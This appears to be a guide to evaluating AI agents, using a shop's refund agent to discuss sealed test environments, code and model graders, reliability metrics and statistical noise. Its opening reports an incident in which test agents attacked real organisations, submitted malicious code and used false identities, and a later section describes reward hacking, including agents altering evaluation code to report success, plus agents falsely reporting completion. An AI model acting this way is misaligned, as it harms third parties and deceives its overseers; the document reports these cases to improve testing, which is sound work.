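A test in July 2026 shows the harm an unsealed environment can allow. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could solve security challenges on simulated networks. It had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* says agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's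 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The activity began on 25 July. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the test, and AISI discovered the activity only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic.

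Faulty tasks partly explain why agents went out of bounds. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. A reference solution that uses only the information given to the agent can help catch mistakes in the prompt.

Internet access also undermined the clean start, because restoring a test machine doesn't erase what an agent has posted online. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

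Instructions to the agent are a weak substitute for a sealed environment. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

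Testers can also be wrong about whether an environment is sealed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude was told it had no internet access. A configuration error had connected it, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. It is also adding finer network controls, live monitoring, and checks that each task can be solved the intended way.

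Even a refund agent with only three tools could send out real money if a test used the shop's live payment account, or write to real customers if it used the live mail system. The test environment should contain fictional customers, a payment account that can't move money, a mail system that delivers nothing, and a network that blocks every connection the test doesn't need. Before each batch of trials, a script inside the environment can try to reach an outside website and the live payment system. The trials should start only if both attempts fail.

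## Grading the runs and checking the graders

Code, models and people make different mistakes when they grade a trial.

### One refund and three graders

A code grader checks records against a stated condition, such as "exactly one $40 refund to the original card". It is fast and cheap and gives the same verdict every time, but it can reject a correct result that takes an unexpected form. A model grader, often called an LLM judge, can assess qualities that are hard to state as a condition, such as whether a reply explains a refusal clearly, but its verdict may change when the grading is repeated. Experts set the standard for both, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. *Counsel* (2026) cites an estimate that a person needs two hours to annotate one transcript from SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks.

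Suppose the refund agent asks for a $40 refund on the cracked kettle, and the payment service answers "request received" but never pays. The agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. The graders might score the run like this:

| Grader | What it sees | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Payment records | Fail: there is no refund |
| Model | The conversation only | Pass: the reply is polite, applies the right policy and confirms the refund |
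| Model | The conversation and the payment records | Fail: the reply is false |
| Person | Everything | Fail: the agent mistook "request received" for a confirmation |

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, give a rule for such conflicts. If comparing the database before and after the run can settle whether a requirement was met, that comparison overrides anything in the transcript. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls an agent's wrong report of completion "false success" and finds that model graders systematically misjudge it.

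The payment records can also be correct when the reply is wrong. If the agent refunds the $40 but tells the customer it will arrive by tomorrow, when card refunds take five days, only a grader that reads the reply will catch the error.

The shop should therefore require each run to pass every grader. Anthropic also recommends partial credit, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps developers see progress, but it can mislead them when they decide whether to release the agent. With four equally weighted graders, a run that pays the customer nothing could still score 75% by passing the graders for identity check, tone and speed.

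### Grading the outcome or the path

Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect. A grader that requires the refund agent to read the customer's order before the policy would fail an agent that reads the policy first, even though either sequence works.

Strict outcome checks can also reject an unexpected solution. In a flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, although Anthropic thinks its solution was better for the customer. The airline might disagree, so someone who knows the policy's purpose should decide whether the solution passes.

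But checking only the outcome misses forbidden steps. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the right result but breaks the rules along the way. On *τ-bench*, 27% to 78% of reported successes contained procedural violations. These included made-up statements to customers as well as skipped policy checks, so the figures don't show how often agents took forbidden actions.

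An agent can even pass by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that ended every conversation immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks in *τ-bench* and 6% of the retail tasks. In the tasks it passed, the correct response left the database unchanged and the grader required no particular text in the reply. Two of the shop's sample tasks, the ones with the already refunded item and the neighbour's order, have the same flaw because they only list things the agent must not do. They should also require a reply that gives the correct reason.

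Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a test is supposed to predict how the agent will behave later. They are responding to some people's view that only results matter in the real world, so a success by an unexpected route is still a success. If a customer has two orders and the agent picks the right one by guessing, it will pay for the wrong item on another day.

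Transcripts can also reveal differences between agents with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well on pass^5 in the airline tasks, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often. Both models are old, but such a difference would matter to a shop with persistent customers.

The two approaches are compatible if the shop grades the path only where its failure criteria require it. For example, the shop can require the agent to confirm the customer's identity before opening an order but leave the other steps up to the agent. Anthropic's sample grader for a refund agent similarly checks the final state of the refund, requires an identity check and a confirmation message, and has a model assess the explanation.

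| Failure | Evidence | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, duplicate or wrong payment | Payment records | Code |
| Order opened before the identity check, or too many tool calls | Log of tool calls | Code |
| False or confusing explanation | Reply, policy and payment records | Model, with samples checked by people |
| Lucky guess about which order the customer meant | Full transcript | Model or person |
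| Case that the policy doesn't clearly cover | Policy and full transcript | Person |

### Testing a code grader

A code grader gives the same verdict each time it grades the same run, but that verdict can be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who cancelled two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent made every database change correctly and correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708, but the grader failed the run because the reply didn't contain "1628".

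Expert review doesn't catch every error of this kind. Zhang and colleagues report that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% of them for tests that could reject valid solutions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks chosen from those that passed the screening. A year later, 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

Zhang and colleagues test a grader on attempts whose correct verdict they already know. For customer-service tasks, these attempts include an agent's run, the same run without its last change to the database, and an empty run. They also delete the grader's checks one at a time. If the grader still gives every attempt the correct verdict without a check, none of the attempts was testing that check.

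The shop could write six short scripts for the kettle task:

- One pays $40 correctly.
- One reads the policy before the order, then pays $40 correctly.
- One does everything except pay.
- One pays $40 twice.
- One pays $40 to another card.
- One does nothing.

The grader should pass the first two and fail the rest.

Failed runs can also reveal errors in the grader. *SENTINEL* (2026) replayed 2,572 failed runs on simulated banking tasks and compared each one with the answer key. Some tasks were impossible to pass, even for an agent that acted correctly, because the key depended on a detail that the bank's policy and the customer's instructions left open or contradicted.

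A coding agent can write the graders, but they need the same checks as any others. Zhang and colleagues had one model write graders in seven ordinary harnesses and in one designed for the task. On *τ²-bench*, the graders' agreement with the official verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 for the ordinary harnesses and was 0.79 for the specialized one. These figures count a missing verdict as an error. The generated graders mostly erred by rejecting correct work. On a set of command-line tasks, those from the specialized harness accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Running the graders on the shop's reference solutions would expose many such errors.

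### Scores that changed after repairs

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it and later 95%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, an account by the benchmark's developers, separates the causes:

| Change | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Original harness and grading | 42% |
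| Claude Code in place of the original harness | 78% |
| Eight tasks regraded by hand and one removed | 95% |

The harness therefore accounted for 36 of the 53 points, and repairs to the tasks and grading accounted for the other 17. Some tasks were ambiguous, and the removed one needed a dataset that was no longer online. Other errors came from rounding. The developers had run each task three times and accepted answers within the range they expected from those results. When all three results were identical, the range had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed even slightly. In Anthropic's example, an agent lost credit for answering 96.12 instead of 96.124991.

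The developers had missed these problems because the best agents could solve only about 20% of the tasks when the benchmark was built. Later agents found correct methods that nobody had expected. The regrading used Opus 4.5's answers, so the 95% isn't comparable with an older model's automatic score.

Errors were even more common in *τ-bench*. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of its 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found mistakes in them in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed all 50 and found errors in 25, including 20 of those 24. In nine of the 25, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

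When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply a pass^5 of 1.6% on the faulty tasks. The review probably missed errors that helped agents pass, because it started with tasks that nearly every agent failed and its rubric covered only failed runs. Tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing would not stand out in such a search.

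A wrong answer key also affects measures other than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident if the grader marks it wrong.

Some grading errors favour one model over another. In several METR tasks, the instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grader required agents to exceed it. According to Anthropic, this penalised models such as Claude that followed the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal scored better.

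A defect in the harness can have the same effect. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts a talk by Marius Buleandra of Anthropic's Applied AI team. A newer model had beaten its predecessor by nine points on a data-analysis test. Before reporting the gain, Buleandra read the transcripts and saw that the newer model routinely limited the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After he fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared. Arize sells tools for reviewing transcripts, so it stands to gain from the lesson, but the mechanism is specific and easy to check for.

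### Calibrating a model grader

Anthropic recommends grading each quality with its own rubric and its own model call. One call could judge whether the refund agent's reason matches the policy, and another whether the reply is clear. If a single call judged both, a well-written reply might get credit for a wrong reason.

The model should also be able to answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, so that a person can grade those runs. The shop should track how often this happens, because a grader that answers "Unknown" to every hard case will look accurate on the rest. Arize adds that the grader should point to the passage that supports its verdict, so that a person can check the verdict without reading the whole transcript.

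The next step is to compare the model's verdicts with those of experts. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) sampled 100 transcripts, 20 from each of five agents, and had three experts label all of them without seeing the model's verdicts. The experts received the same information as the model, so any disagreement reflected a difference in judgment.

This design can't show whether the graders had enough information. A person who read only the conversation about the kettle might also have passed the run. The shop should also have someone with access to all the records grade a few runs.

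Suppose experts and a model both grade 200 of the refund agent's replies:

| | Model passes | Model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 178 | 2 |
| Experts fail | 8 | 12 |

The model and the experts agree on 190 of 200 replies, or 95%. Even a grader that passed everything would agree with the experts 90% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.68 for the model and 0 for the grader that passes everything.

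Precision and recall are more informative about how well the model finds bad replies. Precision is the share of the model's fail verdicts that are correct, here 12 of 14, or 86%. Recall is the share of bad replies that the model catches, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The model's verdicts would give a failure rate of 7%, when the true rate is 10%.

The shop can use these error rates to correct later results. If *f* is the true failure rate, the model will fail a share *r* of replies, where:

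r = 0.60f + 0.011(1 − f)

The 0.011 is the share of good replies that the model wrongly fails (2 out of 180). If the model fails 4% of a new version's replies, the estimated true rate of bad replies is about 4.9%, assuming the model makes mistakes at the same rate on the new version's replies. The recall estimate is also rough. With only 20 bad replies in the sample, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

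Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend checking a balanced sample, with enough transcripts from each class, and using only transcripts that were not used to write the rubric. If the shop oversamples failures to balance the sample, it has to weight the results by each class's actual frequency before estimating an overall failure rate.

As with the lists of failure types, disagreements can show that the rubric is unclear. If two clerks disagree about whether "your return is outside the window" explains a refusal well enough, the shop needs to decide whether a reply must mention the 30 days.

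Arize advises repeating the calibration whenever the grading model or the mix of tasks changes, and recording each version of the model and its instructions. Otherwise, a switch to a stricter grading model could look like a decline in the agent. The shop could have a clerk grade 30 test runs a month without seeing the model's verdicts. Most should be runs that the model passed, because those contain the failures it missed.

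### How well models judge agents' transcripts

In some recent studies, models have agreed with people very closely. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents that must account for a user's preferences, compared a model's verdicts with human labels on 100 transcripts. They agreed on 97.0% of verdicts about whether the agent had completed the task, with a kappa of 0.94, and on 95.7% of individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. Two people each labelled a different half of the transcripts, so the study couldn't measure how often people would agree with each other.

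A second model agreed with the first on 96.4% of the task verdicts. That is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with people, because two models may make the same mistakes.

Models do less well when they have to judge whether the test itself is at fault. Kirgis and colleagues gave two models the policy, the transcript and the answer key for failed airline runs, and asked whether the task was to blame. They compared the results, and the list from Cuadron and colleagues, with the 25 faulty tasks they had found by hand:

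| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuadron and colleagues | 24 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

The models found nearly all the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones. They would work well as a first filter if a person checked each flagged task. Human reviewers from the two research teams gave the same verdict on 82% of the tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 matched Kirgis and colleagues on 80%. Newer models may do better.

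The quality of a model grader can affect which agent a company chooses. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) collected 931 phone-agent transcripts with human labels to compare model graders. More accurate graders ranked the agents more faithfully and gave better estimates of their success rates. Precision alone had no association with how faithfully a grader ranked the agents. A grader can have high precision and still miss many cases it should find, so a company comparing graders should check both false positives and missed cases.

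Using models to check transcripts is expensive, and the money could go to more trials instead. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than completing the task, and that reading a few transcripts closely reveals more than extra runs do. Their argument is most convincing when a score is surprising. For example, more trials would have made Buleandra's nine-point gain look more certain without revealing the defect that caused it.

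### Agents that exploit the test

An agent can also pass by exploiting a weakness in the test, which researchers call reward hacking. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which agents looked up the answers online, found the finished fix in a software project's history, or changed the evaluation code so that it reported success. An agent that passes this way shows some skill, but not the one the test was meant to measure.

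Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. It worked because the official graders ran their tests in an environment that the agent or its code could modify, and relied on the output.

The grader should run outside the agent's environment, and the agent should have no access to the answer key or the scoring code. In the refund tests, the agent should be able to change the payment records only through the refund tool. The grader can read those records through a separate account after the trial ends. A model grader also needs instructions to treat the agent's claims of success as unproven.

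Before using a suite, the shop can run one agent that does nothing and another that prints every record it can find. Any task that either agent passes needs a stricter grader. On *τ-bench*, an agent that printed all the data passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail ones.

Better test design will prevent many exploits, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that designers can't anticipate all of them, especially as agents become more capable. The shop should also read a sample of transcripts from passing runs, starting with tasks that a new version of the agent suddenly solves. If it finds an exploit, it should count those runs as failures, repair the task and rerun the older versions of the agent on it, so that all the scores come from the same test.

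## Measuring consistency, robustness and self-knowledge

Once the refund tasks and their graders are sound, the shop can use them to measure more than the pass rate. It can repeat a task, reword the customer's message, make a tool fail, or ask the agent how confident it is. Rabanser and colleagues used all four methods on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

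They used the 26 airline tasks left in *τ-bench* after they removed the faulty ones, and 165 questions from *GAIA*, which an agent answers by browsing the web, running code and reading files. The airline tasks resemble a narrow job, while the *GAIA* questions resemble an open-ended one.

Each agent faced the tasks under several conditions:

- Repeats: five runs of every task with nothing changed.
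- Rewording: five paraphrases of every task. GPT-4o wrote them to look like real typing, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
- Tool faults: a 20% chance on each call of a timeout, a server error, a "too many requests" reply or a similar fault.
- Altered formats: the same information in a different form. For example, "14:00" became "2:00 PM", and fields and tool parameters got new names.
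- Confidence: after finishing, the agent rated its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100.

### Scoring consistency

If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is:

(2p − 1)²

The formula compares the variance of the results, p(1 − p), with the largest possible variance, 0.25. The agent's score is the average over the tasks.

| Success rate on a task | Outcome consistency |
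|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1 |
| 0% | 1 |

Agent A from the first section, whose results never vary, scores 1. Agent B, with its 75% chance on every task, scores 0.25.

The study's preprint used a faulty formula that gave a consistency score of zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five attempts scored the same as an even split. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's dashboard, four readers reported the mistake. Consistency figures from the preprint are out of date.

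The corrected score is still too high on average when there are few runs. With *n* runs per task and a true success rate of *p*, the average excess is 4p(1 − p)/n. An agent with a true success rate of 80% will average a score of 0.49 over five runs instead of 0.36. The shop should therefore use the same number of runs for every version it compares.

Rabanser and colleagues also measured whether an agent takes the same path each time. One score compares how often each type of action occurs, and another compares the sequence of actions. If the refund agent reads the customer's order before the policy in one run and after it in the next, the first score is 1. The second is 1/3, because turning one three-call sequence into the other takes two edits.

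Another score measures how consistent an agent's resource use (cost, time and number of calls) is between runs. If each varies by 20% of its average, the score is e^−0.2, or about 0.82. The overall consistency score weights outcomes, paths and resources equally.

### Scoring robustness

Robustness is a ratio, capped at 1:

accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions

A refund agent that solves 80% of tasks as written and 72% after rewording scores 0.90, the second rate divided by the first. Rewording, faults and formats each have their own ratio.

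A ratio of averages can hide changes in individual tasks. If rewording makes the agent fail six tasks it used to pass and pass six it used to fail, the ratio is 1 even though 12 results changed. The shop should also compare the results task by task.

### Scoring confidence

Confidence is useful to the shop if it shows which requests the agent should hand over. Rabanser and colleagues measure it in three ways. Calibration compares stated confidence with actual success. They sort the runs into bands by confidence and calculate:

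calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in band b − average confidence in band b|

Here n_b is the number of runs in band *b* and N is the total. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score combines both qualities:

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

In this formula, *c* is the confidence as a number from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Statisticians usually leave out the "1 −", so a lower score is better.

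Here is how three agents would score if each handled eight of ten refunds correctly:

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every request | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 99% on every request | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 95% on the eight correct ones, 20% on the two wrong ones | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The shop calculated earlier that an agent should keep a request only when its chance of failure is below about 7%. Under that rule, the first agent would hand over all ten requests, despite its perfect calibration. The second would keep all ten, including the two it gets wrong. The third would hand over only those two.

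Rabanser and colleagues had the agent rate its own confidence because companies that rent a commercial model usually can't see its internal probabilities, and using a second model as a judge adds cost and delay. They asked for the rating only after the task was finished, when a refund agent would already have issued the refund. The shop would have to ask before the payment tool runs, and test those ratings separately.

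### Small gains in two years

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues found that over about two years of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on *GAIA*, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

The newest models on the dashboard are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all from April and May 2026, so it has no results for later ones such as Claude Opus 5. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on *GAIA*. The airline results for three models, from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, show where the gains came from:

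| Airline tasks | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Brier score | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
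| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The individual measures are more informative than the overall score, which has risen slowly partly because even a weak agent can score fairly high. Claude 3 Haiku failed four tasks in five and still scored 0.70, because it failed consistently and had little accuracy to lose when conditions changed. Robustness makes up a third of the score and had little room to improve, since every agent on the dashboard averages at least 0.84 for it across the two benchmarks.

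### Consistency and model size

Across repeated runs, agents are more consistent in the types of action they choose than in the order they take them. On the harder *GAIA* questions, most models' costs became less predictable, and Gemini and Claude models took many more actions.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Another possible reason is that smaller models fail the same tasks on every run. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for *GAIA* lists an outcome consistency of 0.84 for Claude 3 Haiku, which solved 12.9% of the questions, and 0.60 for GPT-5.5, which solved 62.8%.

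The formula favours agents with very low or very high accuracy. An agent with average accuracy *a* can't have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)², because the average of a set of squares is never less than the square of their average. The lowest possible score on *GAIA* was 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.07 for GPT-5.5. Outcome consistency is therefore a fair comparison only between agents of similar accuracy. For a shop choosing between two models, pass^k is safer because it gives no credit for failing every time.

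### Rewording and tool faults

The models differed more in how they handled rewording than in how they handled faults or format changes. On *GAIA*, the ratio for rewording ranged from 0.66 to 1.00 across the 15 agents. Even the agent with the highest overall reliability on that benchmark scored 0.77, losing almost a quarter of its accuracy. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues think the difference comes from the tools, because an airline request leads to only a few valid sequences of calls, while a slightly different reading of a *GAIA* question can start a different web search.

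Some paraphrases may have changed the task as well as the wording. In one published example, the original question asks about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but one paraphrase names Paris, so the agent no longer has to work that out. The filter Rabanser and colleagues describe removed only formatting leftovers and very short paraphrases. A clerk can check every rewording of a shop's 30 tasks in an afternoon.

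Agents seemed to cope very well with tool faults. On *GAIA*, 14 of the 15 kept at least 95% of their accuracy. But the test was milder than a 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault then retries the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The share of calls that reach the agent as failures is therefore:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

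A refund that takes three tool calls would involve a tool failure in only about 6% of runs. A high score shows that occasional faults did little harm overall, but it is weak evidence of how an agent behaves after a tool fails.

### Better calibration and overconfidence

Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Claude models. On the airline tasks, however, all the agents were still overconfident.

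Higher accuracy can explain part of the improvement in calibration. An agent that always states 90% confidence is badly calibrated if it succeeds 60% of the time and fairly well calibrated at 80%, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on the airline tasks rose by 19 points and the calibration score by 16. If both models were overconfident in every confidence band, their average stated confidence barely changed, from about 88% to about 91%.

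The Brier scores support the same conclusion. An agent that always gave its confidence as 79.5%, which was GPT-5.5's accuracy, would have scored 0.837, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.844. Its discrimination did improve, from 0.57 to 0.72, but 26 tasks are too few to measure that precisely.

Discrimination matters most for deciding what to hand over, and it improved less evenly than calibration. It generally rose on the airline tasks but stagnated or fell on *GAIA*. Rabanser and colleagues also tested whether agents could raise their accuracy on the airline tasks by skipping the ones they were least confident about. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better than skipping tasks at random, and the improvement was modest.

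For now, the shop shouldn't treat an agent's stated confidence of 95% as a 95% chance of success. It can group test requests by stated confidence and use each group's success rate instead. If every group has about the same success rate, the shop needs another signal for handovers, such as the amount of money involved or whether the order includes a gift card.

### Combining rewording with faults

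Rabanser and colleagues changed one condition at a time, but several can change together, as when a customer types carelessly on a day when the payment system is slow. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines such changes in a single measure, R(k, ε, λ), which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* runs of a task when ε sets the amount of rewording and λ sets the level of faults.

Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran in two harnesses: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion, which adds a step where the agent reviews its failures. Gupta ran each condition twice and added some tests of single fault types, for a total of 1,280 runs.

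Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% (5 failures in 160 runs) with the original wording to 88.1% (19 failures in 160 runs) with the heaviest rewording. This rewording also added irrelevant details and corrections partway through, which made the requests harder as well as different.

The faults in Gupta's tests reached the agent directly, so the recovery rates are more useful than an accuracy ratio. Agents in the ReAct harness recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%), and those in the Reflexion harness from 35 of 52 (67%). Gupta concludes that simpler harnesses cope better with stress, but with so few faults the gap could be due to chance. Chance could also explain the finding that "too many requests" replies did the most damage, with 5 failures in 80 runs compared with 1 in 80 for timeouts.

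The evidence on heavy rewording and faults together is weaker still. Gupta reports a success rate of 84.0% for this combination, but no whole number of successes in its 80 runs gives that percentage. Gupta also advises companies to expect 70–80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, but the measured drop from rewording was only about 9 points, and nobody compared the results with an agent in production.

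Neither study tested the fault that matters most for the refund agent. In both, a timeout means that the tool never ran, so retrying is safe. A real payment may have gone through despite the timeout, which is why the shop's suite has a task with a missing confirmation. An agent trained or instructed to retry after every timeout could do well in both studies and fail that task.

### When different tool calls matter

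An agent can reach the same result by different routes, so a team needs to know which differences matter. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, and the models ran with their usual randomness.

The choice and order of tools had an average similarity of 0.87 between runs. The arguments, the details the agent fills in for each call, averaged 0.69. Argument similarity was 0.52 for vague requests, such as one for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, and 0.72 for clearer tasks. The final replies were almost never identically worded, so a test that looks for an exact reply will fail good runs.

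GPT-4.1-mini was about as consistent as the larger GPT-4.1 in its choice of tools (0.92 against 0.91) and scored higher on the consistency of its tool arguments (0.81 against 0.69). The margins of error overlap, but the result fits the finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones.

An agent completed 90.2% of runs correctly when its tool sequences were very similar, compared with 61.2% when they were less similar. Variation in arguments had no significant link with success. Yagubyan concludes that a shop could use tool sequences as a sign of reliability without grading the results.

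Part of that link comes from the grading, which counted a run as correct only if the agent had called all the required tools. Skipping one therefore both changed the sequence and failed the run. Difficult tasks may also cause varied sequences and failures, without either causing the other.

The finding about arguments depends even more on the job. Two differently worded email searches can find the same message, but changing one argument can also turn a $40 refund into a $400 one. The shop should ignore differences in how the agent phrases a search or a reply, but require exact matches for the order number, amount and card.

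### Objections to measuring reliability separately

Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately, despite the objection that a good enough model will be reliable anyway. They accept the objection for an agent that is always right, but say that current agents are far from that point, that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks, and that agents with equal accuracy can differ as much as A and B do.

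The reply about harder benchmarks is less convincing for the shop, whose refund job doesn't get harder each year. As accuracy on a fixed job approaches 100%, the agent's results can vary less and less, and at 99% outcome consistency can't be below 0.96. But the 99% holds only for the requests and conditions in the test, so the shop would still need to test the agent with other wordings and broken tools. It would also need to know whether the failures in the remaining 1% are wrong arrival dates or payments to strangers.

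Another objection is that varied paths do no harm if the result is right, and may even help an agent get round an obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues agree that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should give different ideas each time. They suggest leaving path consistency out of the score where flexibility is useful, but defend including it for work that someone has to audit or reproduce. In their results, GPT-5.5's consistency on *GAIA* is about 0.61 with or without path consistency.

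The most serious objection is that two benchmarks, with one harness for each, are too few. Rabanser and colleagues list both as limitations and plan to test harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex. The benchmark affects the result. On Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, overall consistency is 0.84 for the airline tasks and 0.61 for *GAIA*. The harness can matter as much. Lu and colleagues found that one model's accuracy differed by 11 points between two commercial harnesses.

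Faults in the test harness can also make an agent look more or less reliable than it is. Princeton researchers found that the *GAIA* harness gave agents access to a file containing the correct answer, revealed the benchmark's name in file paths, and let agents open websites that host the answers. A missing component made every task with an Excel file fail. The researchers fixed these problems before publishing the final results.

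The shop can apply the method to its own agent instead of relying on someone else's benchmark. Running each of its 30 tasks five times under each of four conditions (normal, rewording, faults and altered formats) would take 600 trials. It can make a chosen call fail in every fault trial rather than leave faults to chance, so all 150 show how the agent responds.

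## How many runs a decision needs

Those 600 trials would give the shop 150 results under each condition, all from the same 30 tasks. Suppose the old version of the refund agent passed 93% of the normal trials and the new one passes 90%. The shop has to decide whether the new version is worse or the gap is due to chance.

### Two sources of uncertainty

A test score depends partly on which tasks the testers chose. An equally reasonable set of 30 tasks might have included more gift card tasks and produced a lower score. The score also depends on chance in each trial, because an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time.

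Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise, and their variances add up. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. For *N* tasks with *K* trials each, it is:

standard error = √((data variance + prediction variance / K) / N)

Running more trials of the same tasks reduces only the prediction noise, while adding tasks reduces both kinds of noise. Agents A and B from the first section show the difference. A always solves the same 75% of tasks, while B has a 75% chance of solving each task.

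| Test | Standard error for A | Standard error for B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one trial each | 4.3 points | 4.3 points |
| 100 tasks, 10 trials each | 4.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 tasks, one trial each | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |

Real agents have both kinds of noise. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran every combination of three models, two harnesses and two randomness settings ten times on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Across these 60,000 trials, the best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

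One of the agents, DeepSWE-preview in a simple harness, averaged 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs. If the 500 tasks are a random sample of similar repairs, the 95% margin of error is about ±4.1 points for one run and about ±3.6 points for the average of ten runs, so ten times as much computing narrows the margin by only about a tenth.

Turning off the deliberate randomness in word choice didn't make the scores steadier. In one example, two runs of the same model produced identical text for 93 tokens. Then one searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and fixed the bug. The setting also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a team that used it only for testing would be measuring a different agent from the one it releases.

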